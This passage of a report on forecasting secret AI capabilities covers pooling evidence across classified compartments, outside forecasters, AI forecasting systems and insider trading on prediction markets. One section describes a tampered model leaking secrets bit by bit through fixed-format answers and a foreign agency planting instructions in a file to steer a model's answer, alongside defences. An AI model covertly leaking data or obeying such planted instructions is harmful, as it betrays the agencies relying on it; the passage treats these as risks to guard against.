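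*Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* warns of the same danger whenever the average falls on the wrong side of 50%. The correction works when people start from even odds. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of teaching slides, gives an example of three forecasts of 75% and argues that the combined forecast should probably be higher. If each forecaster started at 50% and had independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined forecast should be 96%, while doubling the log-odds of 75% would give 90%. But forecasts of dangerous capabilities often start well below 50%, so an agency that borrowed the correction from another field could easily push its warnings in the wrong direction.

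The push should be away from the shared starting point. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* makes this argument for base rates, meaning how often events of that kind happen. In log-odds, the formula is

pooled forecast = starting point + d × (average report − starting point),

where d is 1 if all the compartments have the same evidence and equals the number of compartments if their evidence is entirely separate. In the example, d = 1 gives 14% and d = 3 gives 59%.

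Sometimes the average needs to move back towards the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 5%, and one compartment has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 while another has separate evidence with a ratio of 1/3. The compartments would report 13.6% and 1.7%, which average 7.7%, but the evidence cancels out, so the combined forecast should still be 5%. On several public data sets, the method in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing* made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, and did so much more often when forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

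The formula needs an accurate starting point. Suppose the person combining the reports wrongly believes that the compartments started from 10%. Reports of 14% then look like weak evidence, and with d = 3 the pooled forecast is only 24%. If that person believes they started from 2%, the forecast is 90%. It is much safer for each compartment to report the likelihood ratio itself. With three ratios of 3, a starting point of 10% gives 75% and one of 2% gives 36%. The starting point still matters, but an error in it no longer compounds across compartments.

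### How much the evidence overlaps

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, model each forecaster as seeing part of a common pool of information. In their example, someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin, flips it, and gets heads. Two forecasters who both see this flip should each give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed, and their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they instead saw different flips of the same coin, and both landed heads, each should still report 2/3, but the combined forecast should be 4/5. Because the two reports are the same in both cases, they aren't enough to determine the right combined forecast.

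Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve, and r is the correlation between any two compartments' evidence once the true answer is fixed, the right multiplier for n compartments is

d = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the same expression that gave the number of independent forecasters a correlated crowd is worth. The formula that Satopää and colleagues derive contains a similar ratio, along with a term for how much the group knows in total. For the three compartments, it makes a large difference even when the correlation is small:

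| Correlation r | Multiplier d | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 59% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 1 | 1 | 14% |

Satopää and colleagues estimate how much forecasters' information overlaps from the forecasts themselves, since people who share information tend to give similar answers. They tested this on 44 superforecasters and 123 questions from the IARPA tournament. A simple average scored 0.132, an average of log-odds 0.128, and their method 0.123, where lower is better. The gain is useful, but each question had between 17 and 34 forecasts, and three compartments are too few for a reliable estimate. Their model also assumes a starting point of 50%, so a government would have to adapt it for unlikely events. They add that forecasts from teams of superforecasters who had already shared what they knew needed little or no push away from 50%.

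Close agreement between compartments should make an official suspect a shared source. Suppose the official starts with a 5% forecast that the laboratory has the model, and that a source would produce a report like these 60% of the time if the laboratory has it and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that all three compartments have such a report is 22% if they share one source and under 2% if they have three separate sources. An official who initially thought these two cases equally likely should now be 92% sure that there is only one source, and the pooled forecast is 17%. Even an official who was initially 95% sure that the sources were separate should forecast 41%, rather than the 59% that would be right if they were certainly separate. Finding out where the evidence came from improves the forecast more than any refinement of the formula.

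If nobody can find out, it makes sense to choose a multiplier that does tolerably well either way. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for the best guaranteed performance when each extra piece of evidence adds less than the one before. They measure a method by how much it improves on the starting point, as a share of the improvement someone with all the evidence would make. With three experts, trusting one at random guarantees a third of that improvement. Averaging guarantees 52%, and pushing the average away from the starting point guarantees about 60%. No method that ignores the starting point can guarantee more than 56%.

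Their multiplier approaches 1.73 as the group grows. Using it in the example gives 26%. If the evidence was separate, the right answer is 59%, and forecasting 26% instead adds 0.11 to the expected Brier score. If there was only one source, the right answer is 14%, and forecasting 26% adds 0.02. Giving the right answer for the wrong case would add 0.20. However, their proofs concern estimates of quantities such as economic growth, so applying the multiplier to log-odds goes beyond what they proved. They also show that no fixed multiplier does well in both extreme cases.

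Palley and Soll suggest getting more information from the forecasters, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. They ask each person for an estimate and for a guess at the average of everyone else's. People with private information expect others to be closer to the common view, so the gap between the two answers shows roughly how much of the group's information is private. In the simplest version of their method, called pivoting, the pooled estimate is

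average estimate + (average estimate − average guess about others).

In the three-compartment example, suppose each compartment knows the 60% and 20% figures above and correctly believes that no other compartment shares its source. Each would expect the others to forecast about 5% on average, so the method raises the forecast from 14% to 22%, which is in the right direction but still far short of 59%. If the compartments knew they shared a source, each would expect the others to forecast 14%, and the method would correctly leave the forecast there. The method fails when the compartments share a source but each thinks its source is exclusive, which is quite likely with the boastful engineer, because it then raises a correct forecast of 14% to 22%.

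Experiments with checkable answers give the method some support. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) compares several versions on data from 12 experiments. In one, people estimated how often a biased coin would land heads. Each person saw some flips that everyone saw and some that no one else did. Pivoting cut the typical error from 7.5 percentage points to 5.3. When everyone with extra information had seen the same extra flips, the error fell only from 9.3 to 8.5. Rilling's own version doubles the correction and did best in eight of the 12 experiments. But the groups had at least 46 people, and his guarantee that his version beats the simple average holds only for large crowds, so the evidence for using it with three compartments is weak.

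### When trading pools private facts

A market among cleared staff avoids the insider-trading problem of public markets and, in theory, can do this multiplication without a central organiser. If the three compartments have separate evidence, the first trader moves the price from 5% to 14%, the second to 32%, and the third to 59%.

*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) proved that this works for a broad class of contracts. Even if there are only a few traders and they hold back information to profit from it later, the price approaches the estimate of someone with all their information. The contract must be "separable", which roughly means that whatever people believe beforehand, unless they are already certain, at least one trader may have information that changes that trader's own estimate. The proof also assumes that traders have unlimited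 opportunities to trade before the market closes, and that they start with the same beliefs about the world and about who might know what. Traders who don't realise that they share a source would still push the price to 59%.

Contracts that aren't separable are easy to write. Suppose a company's network runs either product X or product Y, and an AI model can break into exactly one of them. One compartment knows which product the network runs, and another knows which one the model can break into. If every combination is equally likely, each compartment alone puts the chance of a break-in at 50%, although together they would know the answer. A contract on "the model can break into this network" therefore stays at 50 cents, because nobody has a reason to trade. Neyman and Roughgarden use an equivalent example to show why no formula can work in every case. Any formula would receive the same two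 reports of 50% whether or not the model can break in.

A market can solve this problem if its organisers split the question into two contracts. One pays $1 if the network runs X and the model can break X, and the other does the same for Y. Both start at 25 cents. If both conditions of the first contract are true, traders in the first compartment move its price to 50 cents, and traders in the second then move it to $1. But to write these contracts, the organisers have to know what each compartment's secret is about.

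*Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) shows that even a well-chosen contract can stop being separable after a small change in what the traders know. In its model, the problem nearly disappears if traders can cheaply buy more information as they trade, but compartments exist to prevent that. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found, in theory and in an experiment, that separable contracts may not pool information when traders are unsure of the probabilities and dislike that uncertainty, and that the opening price can then influence the result. Cleared forecasters dealing with a new kind of AI system will often be in the same position as these traders.

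AI agents could replace the human traders, with each agent staying inside its compartment. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents traded on private information in a market with the same logarithmic rule as the American classified market. As the setting became more complex, however, the agents struggled to reason about one another, and the market pooled information less well.

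### How a published number betrays an input

When the market price jumps from 14% to 32%, anyone watching can divide the new odds by the old and learn that a trader has evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3. Cummings, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, point out that anyone who can see the prices in a standard market can reconstruct every trade.

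Publishing only a total at the end is safer, but it can still reveal an input. If there are two compartments, each can subtract its own contribution from the total and learn the other's. If there are three, any two can work together to work out the third's. A series of totals reveals more. If the published forecast is 59% in May and 32% in June, anyone who knows that one compartment withdrew in between can tell how strong its evidence was.

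Payments can leak information in the same way. If forecasters bet against one another and their gains and losses sum to zero, all but one of them can pool their results to work out what the last person won or lost, and perhaps what that person forecast.

Differential privacy limits these leaks by adding random noise. It guarantees that changing any one person's input changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so seeing the result can change an observer's odds about one person's input by at most that factor.

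This protection barely reduces the accuracy of a large crowd's forecast. If 1,000 people each give a probability, no individual can move the average by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the noise needed at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.14 points. With three compartments, the noise ruins the forecast. Suppose each may report a likelihood ratio between 1/3 and 3. One compartment can then change the total log-odds by 2.2, and the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of 3.1. If the right answer is 59%, an error of one standard deviation would change the published figure to 6% or 97%. The error would be larger than that about a quarter of the time.

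Cummings and colleagues found that differential privacy works better for bets in a single round. In their design, each person privately gives the operator a probability and a stake. The operator pays each person according to how their score compares with a noisy average of everyone's scores. At ε = 1, the average reward or loss is 63% as large as in the ordinary version, and honesty is still the best strategy. An agency could use this design to reward forecasters from different compartments without revealing their forecasts to one another. However, the operator sees every forecast and breaks even only on average, and the design doesn't hide the stakes.

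A continuous market can hide trades by adding noise to its price, but a trader can exploit the noise by buying whenever the price falls below their own estimate and selling whenever it rises above. The market's losses then have no limit. Cummings and colleagues proved that a market of this kind can cap its losses only if the privacy factor grows faster than linearly with the number of trades, which soon leaves little privacy.

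They suggested that a fee on each trade might get around the problem, and Frongillo and Waggoner (2017), in *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets*, showed that it can. The fee pays for what traders gain from the noise, and a series of growing markets keeps the total subsidy within a fixed limit. However, each trade can move the price only very slightly. Suppose a market with 1,000 traders at ε = 1 meets the paper's conditions and keeps the noise below five cents with 95% probability. If all 1,000 traders each bought one share, the price would rise by only about eight cents. That might suit a market with a vast number of small trades, but it would not work for three compartments.

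### Four ways to combine the evidence

A government that wants to pool evidence from a few compartments has four practical options. The table assumes that the people and the AI model involved reason correctly.

| Design | Separate evidence (right answer 59%) | One shared source (right answer 14%) | Facts that matter only together | What may leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One integrator admitted to every compartment | 59% | 14% | Finds the answer | Everything, if the integrator talks | A rare person's time, and admission to each compartment |
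| Likelihood ratios with coded source labels | 59% | 14% | Misses it | How strong each item is, and who shares a source | A common register of sources |
| Secure computation of a sum | 59% | 59% | Misses it | The total | Approved software and connections |
| An AI model that reads everything | 59% | 14% | Finds the answer | The answer, or everything if the computer isn't secure | Secure computers, and tests of the model |

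An **integrator** can read the three reports, notice the same engineer in all of them and say 14%. But one person's judgment can easily go wrong, and few people can check the work. An integrator who gives each separate piece of evidence a likelihood ratio of 2 rather than 3 will say 30% instead of 59%. Two or three integrators who estimate separately would be more reliable, but each is another person who could betray every compartment. Governments can reduce that risk by showing integrators only the items that bear on the question, with names and methods removed where possible, but if they remove too much, the integrators won't notice that the reports share an engineer.

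With **coded source labels**, each compartment sends a likelihood ratio for each item of evidence and a code for its original source. If all three send "K7, ratio 3", the person combining the reports counts the evidence once. If two send K7 and the third sends M2, also with ratio 3, that person counts two items, and the odds are 9:19, a probability of 32%. A security officer in each compartment makes the code by hashing the source's name with a secret key that the officers share, so the same name always produces the same code. Like the random number in a sealed forecast, the key prevents anyone without it from testing guesses at the name, so the person combining the reports shouldn't have it.

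This takes little effort per question once the system exists, but the codes match only if everyone uses the same name for the same source. One agency may have a code name for the engineer while another lists only the friend who repeated his claim. Someone therefore has to keep a register linking these names, and it would be among the most sensitive documents in the government. Analysts in each compartment also need to trace each item to its origin, since the friend's message and the engineer's boast are the same evidence.

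**Secure multi-party computation** is a family of cryptographic methods that calculate a result from inputs that nobody reveals. A simple version can add up the compartments' evidence. Each compartment writes its log-odds contribution in hundredths, so a ratio of 3 becomes 110. It then splits this number into three shares by choosing two at random and setting the third so that the three add up to 110, ignoring thousands. For example, the shares could be 417, 268 and 425, which add up to 1,110 and so count as 110. Evidence against the claim is handled the same way, with −110 written as 890. Each compartment keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

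| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A (110) | 417 | 268 | 425 |
| From B (110) | 902 | 51 | 157 |
| From C (110) | 333 | 640 | 137 |
| Total, ignoring thousands | 652 | 959 | 719 |

The compartments announce only the totals in the bottom row, which add up to 2,330. This counts as 330, or 3.30 in log-odds. Adding it to the starting point of −2.94 gives 0.36, or a probability of 59%. A sees 902 and 333 from the other two, but these are random numbers, so A learns nothing from them about B's or C's evidence.

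The calculation is trivial for a computer. Getting permission to connect the compartments' networks is harder, but the shares are small enough for people to carry by hand. The method protects the inputs only while the calculation is running. Once the compartments know the total, the same risks of inferring an input from it still apply. The method also can't detect dishonest inputs. A compartment that wants to raise the alarm could enter a ratio of 1,000, so the rules should cap each contribution.

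A plain sum counts the engineer three times and gives 59%. Software could compare the codes that identify sources, without revealing them, and drop the repeats. That would combine the advantages of the two methods, but officials would have to approve a more complicated program, and it would still depend on the register of sources.

An AI model could read the full files from every compartment on an isolated computer and release only an answer in a format the compartments had agreed on in advance. Unlike a formula, it could detect that three reports describe the same engineer, or that the network runs the product that the model being assessed can break. A single model with access to all the files seems better than a team of agents that each have access to one compartment, because agents had trouble pooling their information in both the trading experiment and the earlier one on split facts.

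Agreeing on a fixed set of answers limits how much information can leak. If the model may reply only with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, there are 11 possible answers, so each reply carries at most 3.5 bits. That isn't enough to reveal a source's name, but a hundred replies could carry 346 bits, enough for about 43 characters of ordinary text. A tampered model could leak a secret a little at a time this way, so the compartments should limit the number of questions and prevent anyone from repeating a question with small changes.

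The computer is a more obvious weak point, because it holds every compartment's files at once. Staff should erase it after each question and keep it off any network. A foreign agency could also plant a document in one compartment with instructions meant to steer the model's answer. Running models from at least two companies and investigating when their answers differ would help. Staff shouldn't rely solely on a model to assess the capabilities of its own developer or a close rival.

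For most questions, the coded labels seem best. They handle shared sources, which cause the largest errors in the example, without requiring anyone to see all the evidence. Secure computation is worth adding when even the strength of an item is too sensitive to show to the person who combines the reports. The most important questions probably justify an integrator. An AI model could work on the same questions for a while so that officials could compare its scores with the integrator's before relying on it.

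The coded labels can still miss facts that matter only together, such as the two facts in the X and Y example. To catch these, forecasters in each compartment can name the missing fact that would most change their forecast. Those who know which product the model can break would ask which product the network runs. A security officer who knows what the compartments cover, but not what is in their files, can then send the question to an integrator.

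## Using outside forecasters without telling them the secret

Most good forecasters don't have a security clearance. Some can't readily get one because they are foreign, their employers won't spare them, or the investigation would finish after the question closes. A government can still use their judgment by asking them about public events that bear on the secret, showing them part of it under contract, or clearing a few well in advance. It can also give them the dangerous task and have cleared experts judge how far they get.

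### Asking the public a nearby question

The RAND Forecasting Initiative collected public forecasts on world events, technology and policy for RAND's research. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University and became INFER at the University of Maryland in 2022. According to the initiative's *RAND Program Update*, INFER was meant to expand from its public site to classified government sites. RAND relaunched it under the RAND name in September 2024 (*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*, 2024), but the programme has since closed. Its archive lists 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people on 409 questions.

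A public crowd can help with a secret question if officials ask it only about the part that isn't secret. Suppose officials know from a spy that a foreign laboratory has a model that is good at breaking into networks, but not whether the laboratory will have enough computing power to use the model widely. They ask the public whether the laboratory will open a new data centre by June, and the crowd says 30%. Cleared analysts put the chance of a large wave of attacks at 60% if the data centre opens and 10% if it doesn't, so the combined forecast is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%. Officials never tell the public why the data centre matters. An error of ten percentage points in the crowd's forecast would change the combined forecast by only five points.

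The archive also holds 183,752 written rationales, and rationales like these may be more useful to a cleared reader than the probabilities. If most forecasters write that the laboratory can't get enough chips, and the reader has seen evidence of a secret purchase, she knows which way their forecasts are wrong and can adjust for it.

For this method to work, someone who knows the secret must choose a useful public question. The Federation of American Scientists proposed that the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions, and named RAND's initiative as one that could run a pilot. Those officials are also the most likely to reveal something through their questions, so the fixed schedules and routine wording described earlier matter here too.

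### Forecasters under contract

A company can show outsiders some of its secrets if they sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind did this for a study published in March 2024. The company tested its Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities, including persuasion, hacking and spreading to other computers without help. It found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. It also commissioned professional forecasters from the Swift Centre to predict when a model would first score highly on its tests. Their median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability.

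This arrangement avoids much of the trouble with vague questions, because the tests already exist and the company can rerun them on each new model. It is also much quicker than getting a clearance, since a lawyer can prepare a contract in days.

But the company pays the forecasters, chooses what they see, and can decide not to publish an alarming forecast. A contract committing the company in advance to send every forecast to a government testing body would remove the last of these problems. The method works only for a company's own secrets, because no private contract can authorise anyone to see classified information.

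### Clearing a few scientists

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly university professors, that has advised the US government since 1960. Members with clearances spend several weeks each summer on technical problems for defence and other agencies. Because the government completes their slow background investigations in advance, it can consult them at short notice.

JASON's members also have careers outside the agencies they advise. That makes it easier for them to deliver unwelcome answers, and it should make their errors less like those of full-time analysts. But JASON chooses its own new members, which tends to produce people who think alike. Its independence is also limited because it needs agencies to pay for its studies. The Pentagon ended its main contract with the group in 2019, and the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons stepped in to keep it going.

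JASON's record on AI shows that a security clearance doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In a study for the Pentagon published in January 2017, the group judged that the effort to build human-level general AI was getting more attention than its size or success justified. That described the field fairly at the time but was a poor guide to the next ten years. Access to secrets probably couldn't have helped much, because the government had few relevant ones. A similar group today would need members with access to what both AI companies and the government know.

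### Letting outsiders try the task

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country with no access to nuclear secrets could design a bomb. It gave the task to a few young physicists who had doctorates but no experience with weapons, and they worked only from published sources. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper, and weapons experts told them what the result would have been. After about three years, the laboratory concluded that the physicists had produced a credible design.

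It measured something that is hard to forecast with or without a clearance. People without clearances couldn't tell whether a design would work, and people with them couldn't easily imagine not knowing what they knew, so the arrangement gave each group only the part it could do.

A government could use the same arrangement to find out how much an AI model helps. It would give the task to several teams, let half of them use the model, and have cleared judges assess the results without knowing which teams had used it. One or two teams would not be enough. Even if each team with the model has a 20% chance of success, five such teams will all fail 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and a careless reader might mistake that result for proof that the model is safe.

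The judges have to be careful about feedback, since each answer they give could teach the outside teams something secret. The teams might also succeed and leave with dangerous knowledge. The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 beginners reduced this risk by using substitute tasks. For hacking, a simulated network serves the same purpose and is much easier to reset.

### Asking outsiders to suppose the secret is true

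Officials can also present a secret as one of several hypotheticals. They ask a panel how likely some disaster would be under each of a dozen conditions, one of which they know to be true. The panel gives them the forecast they need without learning which condition is true.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, used questions in this form, although not to protect a secret. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Both groups then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios in which AI models had gained some capability.

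The median expert gave a 0.3% chance with no conditions, and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments. The generalists' answers were similar. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen their customers and orders.

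Most of the participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. In fact OpenAI's o3 model could already do so by April 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found when they tested it. The two risk estimates had implied the same mistake. If the risk is 1.5% when the condition holds, an overall risk of 0.3% leaves room for at most a 20% chance that it holds (0.3 ÷ 1.5), even if there is no risk at all otherwise. (Medians from a group don't have to fit together exactly, so this is only a rough check.)

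A later survey suggests that the experts' real forecast should not have been 1.5% all along. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had matched the virologists. Their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader, also counting an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage. The panels were different, so the comparison is loose. But people may overestimate how much a development would change their minds, or may decide once a model has passed a test that the test meant less than they thought. An official who relies on a hypothetical forecast should check it against what people say after similar developments become public.

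These were the same people who overestimated the results of the laboratory trial. The superforecasters among them came closest.

| Group | Forecast success without AI | Forecast success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts fell in between. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between groups could be due to chance, though the order held in most of the checks that Parry and colleagues ran. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

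No single correction would fix both of the outsiders' errors, since they underestimated AI on the written test and overestimated it in the laboratory.

### How much do insiders' secrets explain?

Outsiders underestimated AI test scores in other fields as well as biology. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, including his own forecasts for an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

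| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | At least 5 months |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | More than 3 years |
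| Solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 | About 28 years |

If the leaders see a new capability inside their companies six to nine months before the public does, that would explain only part of their better record. The head start would be enough to explain the misses on revenue and task length, but it is far too short to explain a miss of three years, let alone 28.

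Todd blames his errors on how he read public information. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on a logarithmic curve, a test score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 without needing secret information, and his forecasts improved. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a small group outside the companies (one of whom had worked at OpenAI), was among the most accurate forecasts. Events moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

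Leaders may also have done well partly because optimism happened to be right. They have investors to impress, and the same optimism would have produced poor forecasts if progress had been slower. If their advantage came mainly from inside knowledge, it should be greatest for forecasts of the next few months and fade for longer ones. Yet Todd found that even their six-month predictions often came true late. Leaders also control some of what they are predicting, such as how much their companies spend on computing.

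Inside knowledge therefore probably explains less of the gap than how outsiders read public trends. It also can't fully explain disagreements among insiders, since Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree sharply about when AI will reach human level. The conclusion about the gap is tentative because Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and many of them depended on the same burst of progress, so they are fewer separate tests than they seem.

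Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions on AI and other risks that had settled by mid-2025. The institute ran the tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Before a team pays for access to company secrets, it should at least ask its outside forecasters to plot the recent trend and explain why they expect it to slow down.

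### AI systems as forecasters

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about level with the best people on ordinary public questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. In September 2026, Hindustan Times reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

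Results on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, are more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

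A more serious problem for secret questions is that the AI systems may rely on other people's forecasts. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the systems can see the current price. Good Judgment notes that an older model's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price, and that none had clearly beaten it. The superforecasters hadn't either, though their median and one AI system came close. A question about a secret weapon or an unreleased model has no market price to start from, so ForecastBench scores are weak evidence of how well an AI system would answer it.

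Another gap is conditional forecasts, which start from a supposition and are often the forecasts officials want most. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI has matched top human forecasters on traditional questions but lists conditional forecasts among the things researchers still have to test.

### Running many of them on a closed network

A government can't type a secret question into a public AI service, because that would send the question outside its control. It can instead run the models on its own isolated computers, where they could also read classified files. The models would be cheap to use on a large scale. The best bots in one Metaculus tournament cost about $1.40 per question, so a team could update 1,000 forecasts every week for about $1,400 each time, plus the cost of the secure computers.

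An isolated system loses live search. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites a test on live questions in which removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. A one-way link that copies news into the network every day, and lets nothing out, would partly make up for this, but the models still couldn't look up anything the copied material left out. Models also go out of date. The review cites a benchmark on which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years, so slow approval of new models would steadily make the forecasts worse.

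Running more copies of one model adds little. If the errors of 100 copies have a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to 100/(1 + 99 × 0.9), or about 1.1, independent forecasters. Four different models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.4. Quality also matters. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, while the best ten almost matched them. A government would do better to install a few good models from different companies than a thousand copies of one.

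Copies do have a great advantage for research, because a team can start two identical ones, give the file to only one, and ask both the same questions. The difference in their scores would show how much the file helped that model, without the differences in skill, effort and method that spoiled the comparisons between cleared analysts and volunteers. The team also wouldn't have to ask a model to ignore what it knows, which AI models have trouble doing, like the officials in Britain's Cosmic Bazaar. In one experiment that the review describes, the Brier scores of models told to ignore what they knew differed by 52% from those of models that didn't know it.

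The answer might not carry over to people, who could use the file better or worse, but a team could still run this test on every file it might request for its human forecasters, using questions that have since settled but whose outcomes the models haven't seen. The forecasters can also work with the models directly. In an experiment with 991 participants, access to an AI assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, improved accuracy by 24% to 28%.

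### When people with secrets place bets

Public prediction markets have grown quickly, and they pay people to reveal what they know. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, someone bought many Polymarket contracts that would pay out if Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro lost power. American forces captured him on 3 January, and the buyer reportedly collected more than $400,000.

On 23 April, prosecutors charged an active-duty US Army soldier with using classified information to make such bets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, sued him the same day in its first insider-trading case over contracts of this kind, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. The soldier pleaded not guilty (ABC News, *Special forces soldier who won $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture*, 2026). His trial was due to start on 7 December (Cohen, *US soldier faces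 trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*, 2026).

AI companies have the same problem. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The same report says 13 new accounts bet $309,486 shortly before an OpenAI launch. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* adds that a data firm flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, on subjects such as GPT-5's release date. The pattern suggests insider trading but doesn't show who owned the accounts. Prosecutors also charged a Google security engineer with making more than $1 million from bets based on unpublished search data, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). In September, he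 asked the court to dismiss the case.

Such a bet reveals more in a quiet market than in a busy one. Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that an informed trade moves the price much more when the market is quiet. Under the logarithmic rule that the American classified market used, if the liquidity setting, b, is $1,000, a trader can move the price from 10% to 40% by risking $405. If b is $1 million, the same $405 moves it only to 10.04%. Polymarket matches buyers with sellers instead of following this rule, but a trade there also moves the price more in a quiet market. A contract on an obscure AI test is likely to be quiet, so one careless engineer's bet could alert a foreign intelligence service that something had happened.

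In the US, trading on secret information is usually illegal only if the trader broke a duty to whoever supplied it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026). An engineer who bets on an employer's test results has probably broken that duty, but a stranger who guessed the results from public clues has not. Federal employees face a separate ban on trading with information from their work. But one federal appeals court has held that details of an agency's decisions are not "property" under the wire fraud law, which could make some cases about government secrets harder to win.

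The rules tightened in 2026. In February the CFTC warned that insider trading on these markets could be illegal and reminded exchanges that they must police it. Kalshi, one of the largest exchanges, began asking traders in sensitive markets to disclose where they work and set up a channel for whistleblowers, according to yam News' *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026). On 10 June the CFTC proposed a framework for deciding whether contracts involving war, terrorism, assassination or illegal conduct are against the public interest, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A contract on whether criminals will use AI to attack a power grid might well fall under this framework.

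A bill in Congress, the BETS OFF Act, would go further and ban contracts that are not mainly financial, commercial or economic if somebody already knows the outcome. A contract on whether an unreleased model has passed a dangerous-capability test fits that description closely. Banning it would remove a way for secrets to leak, but also a public signal that some outside forecasters use. Losing that signal seems worth accepting for questions of this kind, since a poll can collect outsiders' judgments without offering an insider a large profit.

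A forecasting team should ban everyone who has seen a secret, including outside contractors and the judges who rule on questions, from trading on anything related to it, without waiting for the law to require this. Before each briefing, the team should also look for publicly traded contracts on the same subject and note their prices. If a price jumps the next day with no public news to explain it, the team should investigate whether somebody leaked the secret or traded on it.

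## Estimating a capability that its owner is hiding

A hostile state won't let outsiders test its best AI model, and a company that doesn't want to cooperate can refuse interviews and contracts. Forecasters can still estimate what such a laboratory has by working in three steps:

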